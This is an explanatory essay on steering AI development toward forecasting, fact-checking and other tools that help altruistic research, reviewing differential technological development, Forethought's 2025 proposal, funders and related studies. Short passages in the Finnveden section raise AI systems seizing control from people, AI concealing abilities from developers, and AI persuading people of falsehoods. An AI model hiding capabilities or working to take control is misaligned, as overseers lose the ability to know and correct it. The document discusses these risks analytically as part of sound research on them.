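# Steering AI development toward capabilities that help altruistic research and resource-building

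## What it means to steer AI toward altruistic work

Steering AI toward altruistic work means trying to make AI better, sooner, at the tasks people rely on to help others: forecasting, choosing research, judging where money does the most good, and building up funds and knowledge. Its proponents mostly expect AI to keep improving whether or not they intervene, so they care about which abilities improve first. They are applying an older idea about technology in general, which is that the order in which inventions arrive matters and people can sometimes change it.

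Suppose a foundation has $5 million to spend on child health in one country and wants to prevent as many deaths as it can. It is considering proposals from two charities. One would hand out bednets against malaria, and the other would make small payments to parents who bring their children for vaccination.

The foundation's staff need to know whether families will still sleep under the nets in two years, and whether the government would have bought nets anyway. An AI system could put probabilities on questions like these. If the answers remain too uncertain, the foundation could pay for a survey or a trial before committing itself, and AI could help pick the study most likely to change the decision. An AI reviewer could also check each charity's calculation of its cost per death averted, and might notice that one of them counted the same children twice. The foundation must also consider where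 the $5 million came from and whether there will be another $5 million next year. AI agents might raise or earn money, or keep a usable record of what past grants achieved. This work is part of altruistic resource-building, which means gathering money, knowledge, skills and institutions that can later help others.

Forecasting, choosing studies and checking proposals all draw on epistemic capabilities, the abilities that help people reach true beliefs. These tasks differ in how easily anyone can tell whether the AI did well. A two-year forecast about bednet use can be scored after two years. But a judgment about which grant was better has no ground truth, or independent answer to score it against, because nobody ever observes what the rejected programme would have achieved.

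### Differential technological development

The older idea is differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a response to the weakness of bans. He argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has too many independent powers and too little surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach might be fatal if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could wreck the biosphere. People can still affect the pace of development and perhaps the sequence. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

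He proposed slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, and later writers have tended to emphasize the second. One reason, Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development*, is that restraint fails if even one actor ignores it, while a protective technology may need only one willing funder.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea in 2012. They thought a good outcome from very advanced AI depended partly on first solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value. Solutions to these problems are not technologies in the ordinary sense, so Muehlhauser and Salamon spoke of "differential intellectual progress", as Michael Aird recounts in a 2020 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Differential progress* cites Paul Christiano (2014) for the claim that this kind of progress is extremely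 important from an altruist's point of view. The reasoning is that people create most of the threats that could permanently alter the future. Faster progress across the board brings these threats forward at nearly the same rate as the remedies, so the long-run outcome depends on how fast the remedies advance relative to the threats.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which technologies to favour. Nick Beckstead (2015) doubted it in *Differential Technological Development*, which he wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He called the organisation's ability to predict such matters "highly limited" and said it presumed by default that economic and technological development does good.

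To show the difficulty, Beckstead asked whether the earlier arrival of advanced AI would raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 2100. Earlier AI leaves less time to make it safe, but safe AI might remove other dangers, so the world would spend fewer years exposed to them. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, or about 0.16 points a year. Getting AI one year sooner would therefore remove 0.16 points of other risk. That gain disappears if faster development raises the risk from AI by the same amount, which is about 3.3% of the original 5 points.

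Beckstead had no good way to model how much AI risk a year's speedup would add, but he offered an illustration. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each lost year of research adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, and speeding up comes out slightly ahead. A small change in the assumptions reverses this. In the conference's numbers, the risk from AI is a little over a third of all the other risks combined. If it were half, with the same twenty years of research, speeding up would do harm. Brian Tomasik, commenting under the original post, GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, put the ratio of AI risk to other risks at close to ten to one. At that ratio, a 0.12% increase in AI risk is enough to cancel the benefit of speeding up by a year.

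The assumptions were also a problem. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, speeding up AI doesn't help with nanotechnology, because AI would come first anyway. Preparation may have diminishing returns, or it may work better once AI is further along. Who gets advanced AI first could matter as well as when it arrives. Beckstead had little confidence in the conference's figures even in 2015, and they deserve less now. But a funder still needs forecasts about several other technologies to judge whether one should come sooner.

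*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) is slightly more hopeful. It divides protective technologies into three types, which Sandberg, a coauthor, illustrates in his own chapter. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less danger. Applying this approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to change its timing, and the paper finds both "sometimes viable". The subtitle of the October 2022 version proposed a "responsible innovation principle", which the later version weakened slightly to "an innovation governance consideration".

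Sandberg's history of failed predictions explains some of that modesty. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his book on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it, and American engineers drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction works better when the danger follows from a defining feature, such as the energy in a nuclear reaction, or when a technology improves in small steps. He thinks it works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are usually mixed.

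### Where the literature comes from

Much of this writing comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Benjamin Todd's *Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* (2014) describes the side of the movement that outsiders noticed: cash for poor Kenyan farmers, bednets and cheap medicine. Another part of the movement worries mainly about catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilisation, and most writing on differential technological development comes from that part.

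The people writing about this idea form a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Beckstead had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandbrink and colleagues later developed their paper. The people he thanked for comments on his essay include Bostrom, Christiano, Sandberg and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who went on to co-write one of the main proposals about AI tools. Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. In the forum post announcing their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that discussion of the concept had stayed "within a limited community", and that as far as they knew theirs was the first academic article to set it out comprehensively. Economists also study what steers invention, under the name "directed technical change", but their work has mostly dealt with wage inequality.

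The movement's two concerns also lead to different versions of the idea. Differential technological development aims to reduce risk, but Aird points out that many good actions have other aims. Bednets may be worth funding because they save infants now, regardless of their effect on the chance of a global catastrophe. Similarly, an AI system that helps the foundation choose between nets and vaccination could be well worth having even if it protects no one from a dangerous technology. The case for building it would then depend on how much it improves the foundation's grants.

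### From whole technologies to capabilities within AI

AI is now about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and whether it is good or bad is the sort of question Sandberg expects people to get wrong. In 2002, Bostrom treated superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as one technology, and on balance he wanted it early, partly because it "could advise us on policy". Beckstead's model likewise has a single arrival date for advanced AI. It was natural to discuss AI this way when there was little of it to examine.

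Differential AI development has a narrower focus, on individual AI capabilities and applications. Some are risk-generating, such as skill at designing pathogens, while others are risk-reducing, such as skill at detecting an outbreak. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, criticises existing plans for an international AI project for omitting this approach, particularly the speeding up of helpful capabilities. Forethought's earlier *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) made a broader case for speeding up protective tools.

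The narrower question is easier to answer only if the capabilities that help altruistic work can be developed separately from others, and they may not be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same system can serve good and bad purposes. A model that reasons better about malaria may well reason better about everything else.

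### How AI gets better at a task

If the foundation wants better forecasts from AI, somebody could improve the model, build a better tool on top of an existing model, or get the foundation to use what already exists. These options cost very different amounts and need different people, though people often treat them as the same thing.

AI companies do most of the work of improving the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and its abilities depend on data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". During training, the stage of development that uses the most compute, computers process enormous amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts that data well. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good work, or reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. For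 example, they could make it a better forecaster by rewarding it for giving high probabilities to events that later happened and low probabilities to those that didn't.

Outsiders can still influence this stage, for instance by supplying data or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks also cause some of the progress they measure. Forethought notes that a good metric gives developers something to aim at and can let a system learn automatically from its own scores. This favours work with answers that can be checked against known outcomes. Forecasting qualifies because new outcomes become known every day, whereas a benchmark for grant-making needs somebody to decide what the right grant was.

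A programmer can build a tool without changing the model's weights by writing a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, steps and sub-tasks. For the bednet question, the scaffold might have the model search for past surveys of net use, make several separate estimates, look for reasons each could be wrong, and average the results. A small team can do this in weeks. The next model may make the scaffold unnecessary, but Forethought argues that the effort can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes during a critical period.

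Running a model also takes compute, and using more of it can produce better answers. A chip busy with one user's work is not available for another's, and Sastry and colleagues report that academic and nonprofit projects often struggle to get enough compute when they bid against richer buyers.

The foundation may also have trouble using the forecasts. Its staff may distrust them, be unable to send confidential applications to an outside company, or have no point in their process at which a probability would change anything. A better model wouldn't solve these problems, but a clearer interface, a public track record or stronger privacy protection might.

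As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that plan, use software and run for hours on their own. They are best at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. They can often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. They do less well across the wider range of paid work, where a good result is harder to define and check. Some leading models also still guess when they lack a fact, so the foundation's staff would need to check any figure about net use.

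## The 2025 Forethought proposal to speed up protective AI tools

In March 2025, Forethought published *AI Tools for Existential Security*, in which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose a practical plan for differential AI development. They consider rapid AI progress the largest source of existential risk today, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to civilisation's prospects. They want people who worry about this risk to get certain AI tools into use sooner than companies would on their own.

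The proposal starts from the premise that some AI applications make catastrophe less likely, and it sorts the promising ones into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, help people anticipate what will happen. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiators, help groups reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Risk-targeted tools each address a specific danger, and one example is a system that detects new pathogens. Some of these tools could also do harm. A small group might use coordination tools to take and keep power, and a tool that makes threats more credible could set off a race to extort rivals.

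The clusters leave out many useful applications of AI. In a conversation with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob called AI for medicine and for tutoring children probably quite beneficial, but wanted to put existential risk first. The proposal is therefore not aimed at a foundation choosing between bednets and vaccination payments, though such a foundation would want many of the same epistemic tools.

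The next premise is that people can make a tool arrive sooner. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. The possible gain may be a few weeks or months for tools with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years for tools that few customers ask for or that are hard to imagine in advance. Money and talent keep flowing into AI, which suggests that good opportunities remain. Vaintrob added that models often have an ability months before anyone turns it into a usable product. These observations are about the industry as a whole and don't show how much sooner any particular tool could arrive.

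Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then argue that even a small shift in timing can matter. When AI improves quickly, a month's lead may mean a large difference in capability. A small shift may also bring a risk-reducing capability into use before the risk-generating one it counters, instead of after it. Their last premise is that one group can usually speed up a protective application alone, whereas delaying a harmful one more often requires wide agreement.

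All four premises have to hold for the same tool. Altruists can do little to speed up a tool that companies are already racing to build, and getting a tool a few months sooner makes little difference if the danger it protects against is ten years away.

### How much a few months can change

Some invented numbers help in examining the claim about order. Suppose forecasters expect an AI system that detects outbreaks to arrive 3 months after an AI system that helps amateurs design pathogens. Both dates are uncertain, so treat the gap between them as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 months. The detector comes first if the gap turns out to be less than zero, and the probability of that is Φ(−3/6), or 0.31. (Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its mean.)

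Now suppose a donor's project makes the detector arrive 4 months earlier than it would have without the project. This difference is the project's counterfactual speed-up. The detector is now expected 1 month before the danger instead of 3 months after it, and the probability rises to 0.57.

The project may also cause spillover, meaning that work intended to advance helpful capabilities also advances dangerous or general ones. If spillover brings the danger forward by 2 months, the donor loses half of their head start.

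| What the project does | Expected arrival of the detector | Chance the detector comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months after the danger | 0.31 |
| Detector 4 months sooner | 1 month before | 0.57 |
| Detector 4 months sooner, danger 2 months sooner | 1 month after | 0.43 |
| Detector 4 months sooner, danger 6 months sooner | 5 months after | 0.20 |

The increase from 0.31 to 0.57 equals the probability that the danger arrives in the 4 months between the detector's new date and its old one, the only case in which the project changes which comes first. Speeding up the detector therefore helps most when the two are expected at about the same time. If forecasters expected the detector a year after the danger, the same 4 months would raise the detector's chance of coming first only from 0.02 to 0.09. A donor needs decent forecasts of both technologies to identify the close cases, and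 Beckstead thought his own organisation was bad at that kind of prediction.

The donor gains nothing if the spillover is 4 months and makes things worse if it is 6. Even in the 0.43 case, the donor does some harm that the probability doesn't include, because there are also 2 fewer months to prepare every other defence against the pathogens.

Forethought also points out in a footnote that people need time to build other systems on top of a protective capability, so it has to arrive some time before the danger does. If hospitals take 3 months to install the detector, the chance that they are using it before the danger arrives is 0.16 without the project and 0.37 with it. The donor might do better to spend some of the money on the hospitals.

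### Four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt look for inputs that an outsider can direct at one application of AI. They exclude learning algorithms and most model architectures, which are usually too general to speed up only one application, and identify four other inputs.

One is data, including ways of scoring a system's work. Forethought suggests collecting examples of identified mistakes, as well as working notes and conversations that researchers normally don't publish. The child health foundation could gather its old cost-effectiveness calculations and the errors its reviewers later found, which developers could use to train and score an AI reviewer. Forecasting needs data with reliable dates, because training text written after an event may reveal the outcome. Vaintrob thought that obscure events, such as developments in a small town, might serve better than famous ones, which leave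 traces throughout a model's training data. Clinic attendance in a few rural districts would be another example of an obscure event.

Developers who train a system to score well on one measure may also make it better at other things, so Forethought prefers measures that cause less of this spillover. It adds that some spillover is compatible with a net gain on the intended task.

Another way to speed up these tools is to improve the scaffold around a model and post-train the model for a particular job. Vaintrob cited 2023 research by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, which found that such improvements could be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. For the foundation, a programmer might write a scaffold that takes a charity's claim about deaths averted, traces the citations to the original trial, and checks whether the children in the trial resemble those the charity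 plans to serve.

As AI systems do more and more research themselves, choosing what to research becomes largely a matter of choosing how to allocate computing power. An AI company could, for example, give a block of computing time to automated work on malaria vaccines and delay a commercial project. Forethought wants altruists to win over the company leaders and officials who make such choices. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that one group can act alone, because a donor can buy some computing time but only the company can redirect its own.

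The last lever is removing barriers outside the AI that keep people from using it. For example, a health ministry that is not allowed to send patient records to a foreign company could use a version that runs on its own machines. Vaintrob returned to adoption several times in the podcast. Asked what people might regret in ten years, Vaintrob named slow-moving institutions as something they would wish they had started on earlier.

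A field test on the social network X shows how much such barriers can matter. X's Community Notes feature lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write 1,614 of these notes over three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger leanings, particularly on the right.

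Yet only 13% of the AI notes became publicly visible, compared with 18% of the human notes. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. When a post received both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's scoring method gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 to 0.18, but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display. It looks as if a change in X's rules would have helped the system more than a better model.

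Outsiders can also use these methods indirectly. Forethought suggests that if developers lack good data, a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting the data oneself. Vaintrob mentioned the option of promising to pay whoever gets many people to use a fact-checker, which would reward adoption as well as accuracy.

### The 30% estimate

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should make this work their focus now, and they could easily see the share passing half once AI applications matter more. Forethought gives several reasons. AI will do a growing part of all important work, so people who direct it can influence far more labour than they could supply themselves. The area is underexplored relative to its importance. Many people can build tools at the same time, whereas people in policy often compete for the same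 few positions of influence.

In the podcast, Vaintrob called 30% "just a loose number" and guessed that it meant at least five times as many people as were then doing such work. The reasons support an increase, but they don't show that 30% is a better target than 10% or 50%. Showing that would require estimating how quickly the good projects run out and what the newcomers would otherwise have done. For example, someone who leaves a job preparing hospitals for a pandemic in order to build an outbreak detector may be giving up the work that would have put the detector to use.

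The advice for people who stay in their current jobs is easier to accept. They can write down how they work, keep examples of good work, and identify frequent tasks with clear inputs and outputs. A grant-maker who does this will find it easier to hand work to AI later, and the records will help new staff either way.

### Why speed up rather than slow down

Bostrom's original idea included slowing harmful technologies. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) keeps that as part of the overall effort but considers it less promising, and less neglected, than speeding up protective tools.

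One reason to speed up protective tools is that slowing technology down creates opponents. Many people are sincerely trying to advance powerful technologies, and delay means giving up some of their benefits. Vaintrob gave the example of losing medical research because of fears about engineered viruses. But almost everyone can support a better outbreak detector, whatever they think about AI.

The other reason is practical. It resembles Sandberg's point that restraint needs everyone, while a protective technology may need only one willing funder. If altruists talk one investor out of a risky project, another may take it up. Vaintrob observed that in climate policy, pollution taxes and support for clean energy both have a role, and that the support has had a lot of success. Governments can do both, but a small group of altruists can't impose taxes.

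Vaintrob acknowledged that acting without agreement risks the "unilateralist's curse". When many groups can each take an action alone, the group that most overrates its benefits is likely to go ahead. Suppose ten groups are considering a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one group builds it. Requiring other people's consent is slow, but it would catch some of these mistakes. Vaintrob's answer was that people should take more care not to speed up frightening things, which leaves each group to check its own judgment.

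The authors also see promise in favouring safer ways of building AI. For instance, an agent made from a language model and a scaffold may be easier to inspect than one trained end to end. But the authors warn that rich companies often develop the dominant methods, and that advancing a method may speed up AI in general more than advancing one application does.

### Would companies build the tools anyway?

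Somebody will probably try to sell any valuable tool, so companies may have already taken the best opportunities. Altruists may also scare off a commercial investor who would have built the same tool, in which case it arrives no sooner. And some of what they build with great effort may be trivial to copy once AI can do the building.

Forethought accepts all of this and replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which may be long enough. Altruists can also choose tools that bring in little revenue, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human participants or biological experiments. A successful prototype might lead companies to enter a field they had ignored.

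Poor commercial prospects and poor adoption often have the same cause. Vaintrob's examples of neglected users were government officials and others who won't spend much on technology. If an aid ministry has neither the budget for a forecasting tool nor the wish to use one, companies won't build it, but a donated tool may also go unused. Moorhouse raised the opposite problem with cybersecurity, where he expected AI companies to pay enormous sums to protect themselves. Vaintrob thought governments were clearly investing too little, but admitted to not knowing the industry well. Altruists can use the reply to decide where to look for neglected tools, but it doesn't establish how many of those tools people would use.

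Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invited work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning until February 2026, gives a more specific account of what companies will leave undone. The grant-maker expected companies to deal with glaring failures, such as invented court cases, because these put customers off. It expected subtler errors and biases to last longer, since they may not hurt sales. This seems right for charity research, where a report that overstates a charity's effect by a third reads just as well as a correct one, and the customer may never find out.

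Later events on Community Notes support the objection. X began accepting automated notes in July 2025. Less than a year later, in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that became visible, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* made a larger comparison, covering 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including those from 24 active AI accounts. The dominant AI accounts are anonymous, so it is hard to say how much of this work was commercial. But because builders moved so quickly once X allowed automated notes, a donor who wanted AI fact-checking sooner would probably have done better to persuade X to allow them earlier than to pay for one more note-writer.

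There may still be opportunities in related work. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young described plans to raise money for an organisation that would improve an AI note writer and push other social networks to adopt X's open-source scoring algorithm. X is now crowded, so promoting the algorithm to other networks looks like the better use of a donation.

### Will the next model make the work obsolete?

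General advances in AI have often overtaken specialised systems. Forethought cites the older translation programs that deep learning replaced. Vaintrob compared doing work that the next model will overtake to digging a hole by hand while an excavator is on its way.

The authors answer that a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at the right time. In the outbreak example, the donor was paying only to have the detector 4 months sooner, so it makes no difference if a new model replaces it after that. The lead matters only if the danger arrives during those months. The authors also hope that some gains will compound, as when a better forecasting tool produces data that helps train its successor. They recommend work that is likely to stay useful when models change, such as good datasets, over scaffolds made for one model.

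This answers the claim that obsolete work is wasted, but it makes timing very important. Someone has to judge in advance which months will be critical, and a short lead leaves little room for error. The gains may compound, but Forethought gives no example of an early protective tool that led to a lasting advantage. The advice about datasets is easier to rely on, because a record of which vaccination programmes reached their targets will be useful to the foundation whichever model it uses.

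### Does the work speed up AI in general?

Readers who think AI is already moving too fast will be suspicious of any project that makes it more useful. Forethought sorts such projects by how close the tool is to AI research. Automated negotiation, for instance, seems peripheral. It might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but it might also draw talented people away from work on the underlying models. Forethought expects the net effect on the pace of AI to be very small.

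They concede that other tools could noticeably speed up AI as a whole. Automating research in one field, for example, may help people automate it in others. In such cases, they propose weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. They add that, however much someone dislikes faster AI, a protective tool will likely be worth speeding up in some circumstances.

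That last claim is weak, because it would be true even if most such projects did harm. The proposed comparison is the right one, but the authors don't estimate either side of it for any actual tool. It is also hardest to make for automated AI safety research, where they see some of the largest benefits. That research uses much the same skills as other automated AI research, so its spillover could be large. How large depends on how closely AI's abilities rise together, which would need to be measured.

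Coefficient Giving considered the same risk before inviting proposals and judged that the net effect was more likely to be good. It cited the modest amount of money, the focus on tasks at the end of the pipeline rather than the models themselves, and the chance that such tools would make AI better calibrated and more transparent. It also tried to exclude work that would reward agentic or deceptive abilities. The modest amount is a poor argument, because a small programme would probably do less good as well as less harm. The limits on what grantees may build are a better one, because they could improve the ratio of good to harm.

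### What funders have paid for

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran the programme closest to the proposal. From 14 July to 3 October 2025 it held a fellowship for people starting work on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Fellows received $25,000 to $50,000 for the twelve weeks, use of a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and, in some cases, the prospect of further support. Forethought acknowledges that FLF had also supported Cotton-Barratt's work, so the fellowship was not an independent endorsement of the idea. According to a later reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, and it was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships.

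FLF also helped pay for *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study of whether chatbots change people's minds in a good way. Its standard was the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern.

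The match was only partial, because deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues also advise developers not to train models to score well on their benchmark, since a model could produce the same shifts in opinion by different means. The benchmark is therefore less useful for steering development than for checking finished models.

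The study was partly funded by a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. The two run a $1 million programme for AI that promotes truth-seeking. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 builders chosen from hundreds of applicants. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces a second group, whose projects include a news monitor that sets opposing views of a story side by side.

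Coefficient Giving planned to spend much more, about $8–10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than planned.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has funded both forecasting and research tools. It gave one grant to the forecasting platform Metaculus for an open-source forecasting bot and another to a University of Cambridge project that aims to automate at least one part of AI safety research. When it opened its hubs, Foresight's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* also offered free computing time, even to people without a grant.

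Foresight Institute's priorities have since changed. Its 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, names three areas: computing hardware that individuals or communities own, coordination and accountability, and AI-led work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. Applications closed on 31 October and review takes about three months, so applicants can expect answers around the end of January 2027. Grantees have to publish their code, data and results. This lets charities with no software budget use the tools for free, but it also lets AI companies use anything in them that would improve their general models.

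## Whether AI can get better at understanding without getting better at everything

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan works only if a project speeds up helpful tools more than dangerous ones, but they did not estimate the difference for any actual tool. The researcher Lukas Finnveden addressed the same difficulty seven months earlier in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wanted AI's epistemic capabilities to be high compared with its other capabilities, especially the dangerous ones, and tried to explain why the two might not improve together.

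Finnveden is mainly concerned about catastrophe. He thinks most of the risk that AI systems will seize control from people comes from "unforced errors" by leaders who don't want that outcome but underestimate its likelihood. His estimate of this risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. He gives no calculation for this, but this view explains why he wants AI companies and governments to have good AI advice early. He also expects early differences in how well people reason to persist, because people who reason badly find it harder to recognise better methods.

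### Three contrasts

Finnveden first compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. If a charity's AI can argue for bednets equally well whether or not they work, a convincing argument from it is no evidence about the nets. Developers could easily make this problem worse by accident, because it is easier to measure whether a system changed someone's mind than whether the new belief is true. Finnveden cites one early test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

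He also contrasts understanding and predicting the world with building new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building includes programming, robotics, and research and development in AI and biology. Finnveden suspects, though he isn't confident, that it is good for understanding to be ahead of building, because new technologies could cause accidents or help people make biological weapons. This reason matters less to the child health foundation, which would welcome AI that designs a better malaria vaccine as well as AI that chooses better grants.

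Finally, he contrasts knowledge that developers can direct toward their own goals with knowledge that an AI can use for its own. Suppose a company trains an AI to predict share prices. The AI might form many useful hypotheses about the world, but the company would see only its predictions. An AI with goals of its own could then surprise people with abilities they didn't know about. Even if the AI had no such goals, people would get its full ability only on tasks with an easily measured result, such as profit.

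Finnveden favours getting at the hidden knowledge through research on "scalable oversight", which helps people supervise AI on work they can't check unaided. For example, an AI reviewer could break its criticism of a charity's calculation into small steps, and the foundation's staff could check a few of them. This makes better use of knowledge already in the model, so it need not make the model more capable. But a method that improves a model's work on malaria policy may also improve its work in other areas, such as chip design.

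### Is understanding really different from building?

Finnveden offers four reasons to think so, and acknowledges exceptions to all of them.

Feedback is usually better in engineering. A programmer who writes a scaffold to trace citations can run it and see within minutes whether it finds the right trial, while the foundation has to wait two years to score its forecast about bednet use. But over short periods, forecasting has better feedback than much of medicine. A weather forecaster can get a score every morning, while a malaria vaccine needs years of trials.

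Engineers can also rely more on precise mathematical models. They can calculate how long a vaccine fridge will stay cold after a power cut, but no equation gives the chance that a health ministry will buy nets next year. This difference also has exceptions. Epidemiologists have used equations for malaria transmission for over a century, and drug developers have no model of the human body good enough to predict which drugs will fail in trials.

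Technology tends to divide into parts, so someone can improve a fridge's compressor while knowing nothing about its thermometer. But an analyst judging whether a ministry will buy bednets has to consider its budget, the next election, other donors' plans and the local mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide together. Some charity research does divide neatly, such as finding every randomised trial of bednets and pooling the results. A foundation would probably welcome a tool for this, but Finnveden considers such a tool too narrow, because automating the task perfectly might still do little for strategic work as a whole.

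The last difference is that experts' political loyalties can affect both their advice and their judgment of an AI's advice. Whether a program crashes doesn't depend on its author's politics. Finnveden contrasts checking code for a hidden backdoor with predicting the effects of an American deal with China about advanced AI. Some altruistic questions are easier to separate from politics. Hardly anyone has a partisan stake in how many bed nets one district still uses, and although vaccines are political, researchers can test whether one works even when people disagree about requiring it.

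The exceptions suggest that the useful distinction is between work that people can check quickly and work that they can't. Most work on understanding, but not all of it, is hard to check quickly. Finnveden concludes only that the differences affect which methods work best, and that this may create opportunities to advance understanding ahead of building. Understanding and building could still rely largely on the same underlying abilities.

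### Two filters for useful work

Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI's judgment today to be irrelevant within a couple of years, so he proposes two filters.

One test excludes problems that more computing power will solve by default. It comes from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to methods that make good use of growing computing power. A scaffold with a fixed step for finding how often similar events happened in the past would probably fail, since Finnveden expects later systems to determine when to take that step. A system in which AI writes forecasting questions, waits, and looks up the answers would pass, because more computing power lets it produce more questions, and developers can train future models on them.

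The other filter excludes work that companies already have strong reasons to fund, such as making AI better at long tasks or at using ordinary software. Finnveden also advises against working on how to train models on AI-written text, because it would be so useful for AI capabilities in general that other researchers will pursue it. This filter should therefore reduce both duplicated work and spillover into general capabilities.

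The filters can conflict. If a method improves steadily with more computing power, companies with a lot of computing power have a reason to adopt it, so automatic question-writing could stop being neglected as soon as it works well.

Finnveden's suggestions about historical data are more likely to stay neglected. Researchers could test long-range reasoning without waiting decades by asking a model that had seen nothing written after a certain year to forecast later events. One way to get many such models is to train a single model on text in chronological order and save copies along the way. Nobody can add chronological training to a finished model, and a company won't risk an expensive training run on it until small trials show that it does no damage. Even dating the text is difficult, because publishers update old articles.

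He also wants experiments on which arguments and conversations with AI lead people toward the truth. These are more urgent than experiments on AI alone, because researchers can withhold recent history from a model but not from a person.

Finnveden sees a use for short-lived work. It might show AI companies and governments how good AI advice could become, so that they invest in it and prepare for it. He is only somewhat convinced, because leaders may judge a model by their general impression of how clever it is, and few organisations have adopted human forecasting. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, though, partly because AI developers are already used to scoring their systems.

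### The feedback objection

If feedback is better in mathematics and engineering, AI may improve there first while its judgment lags. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, makes this objection in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He has warned for several years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because companies train AI with enormous amounts of data or with fast, cheap feedback, and those fields have neither. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he also discusses whether the lag is inevitable.

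Dai very probably also wrote a blunter comment under a later Forethought essay on AI and epistemics, since the argument and much of the wording are the same. The commenter could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions were reasonable, and trust the answer. The commenter had noticed no improvement in this, even as AI got much better at mathematics and programming. This is one person's experience, but it fits the pattern that AI is strongest where a computer can check the result.

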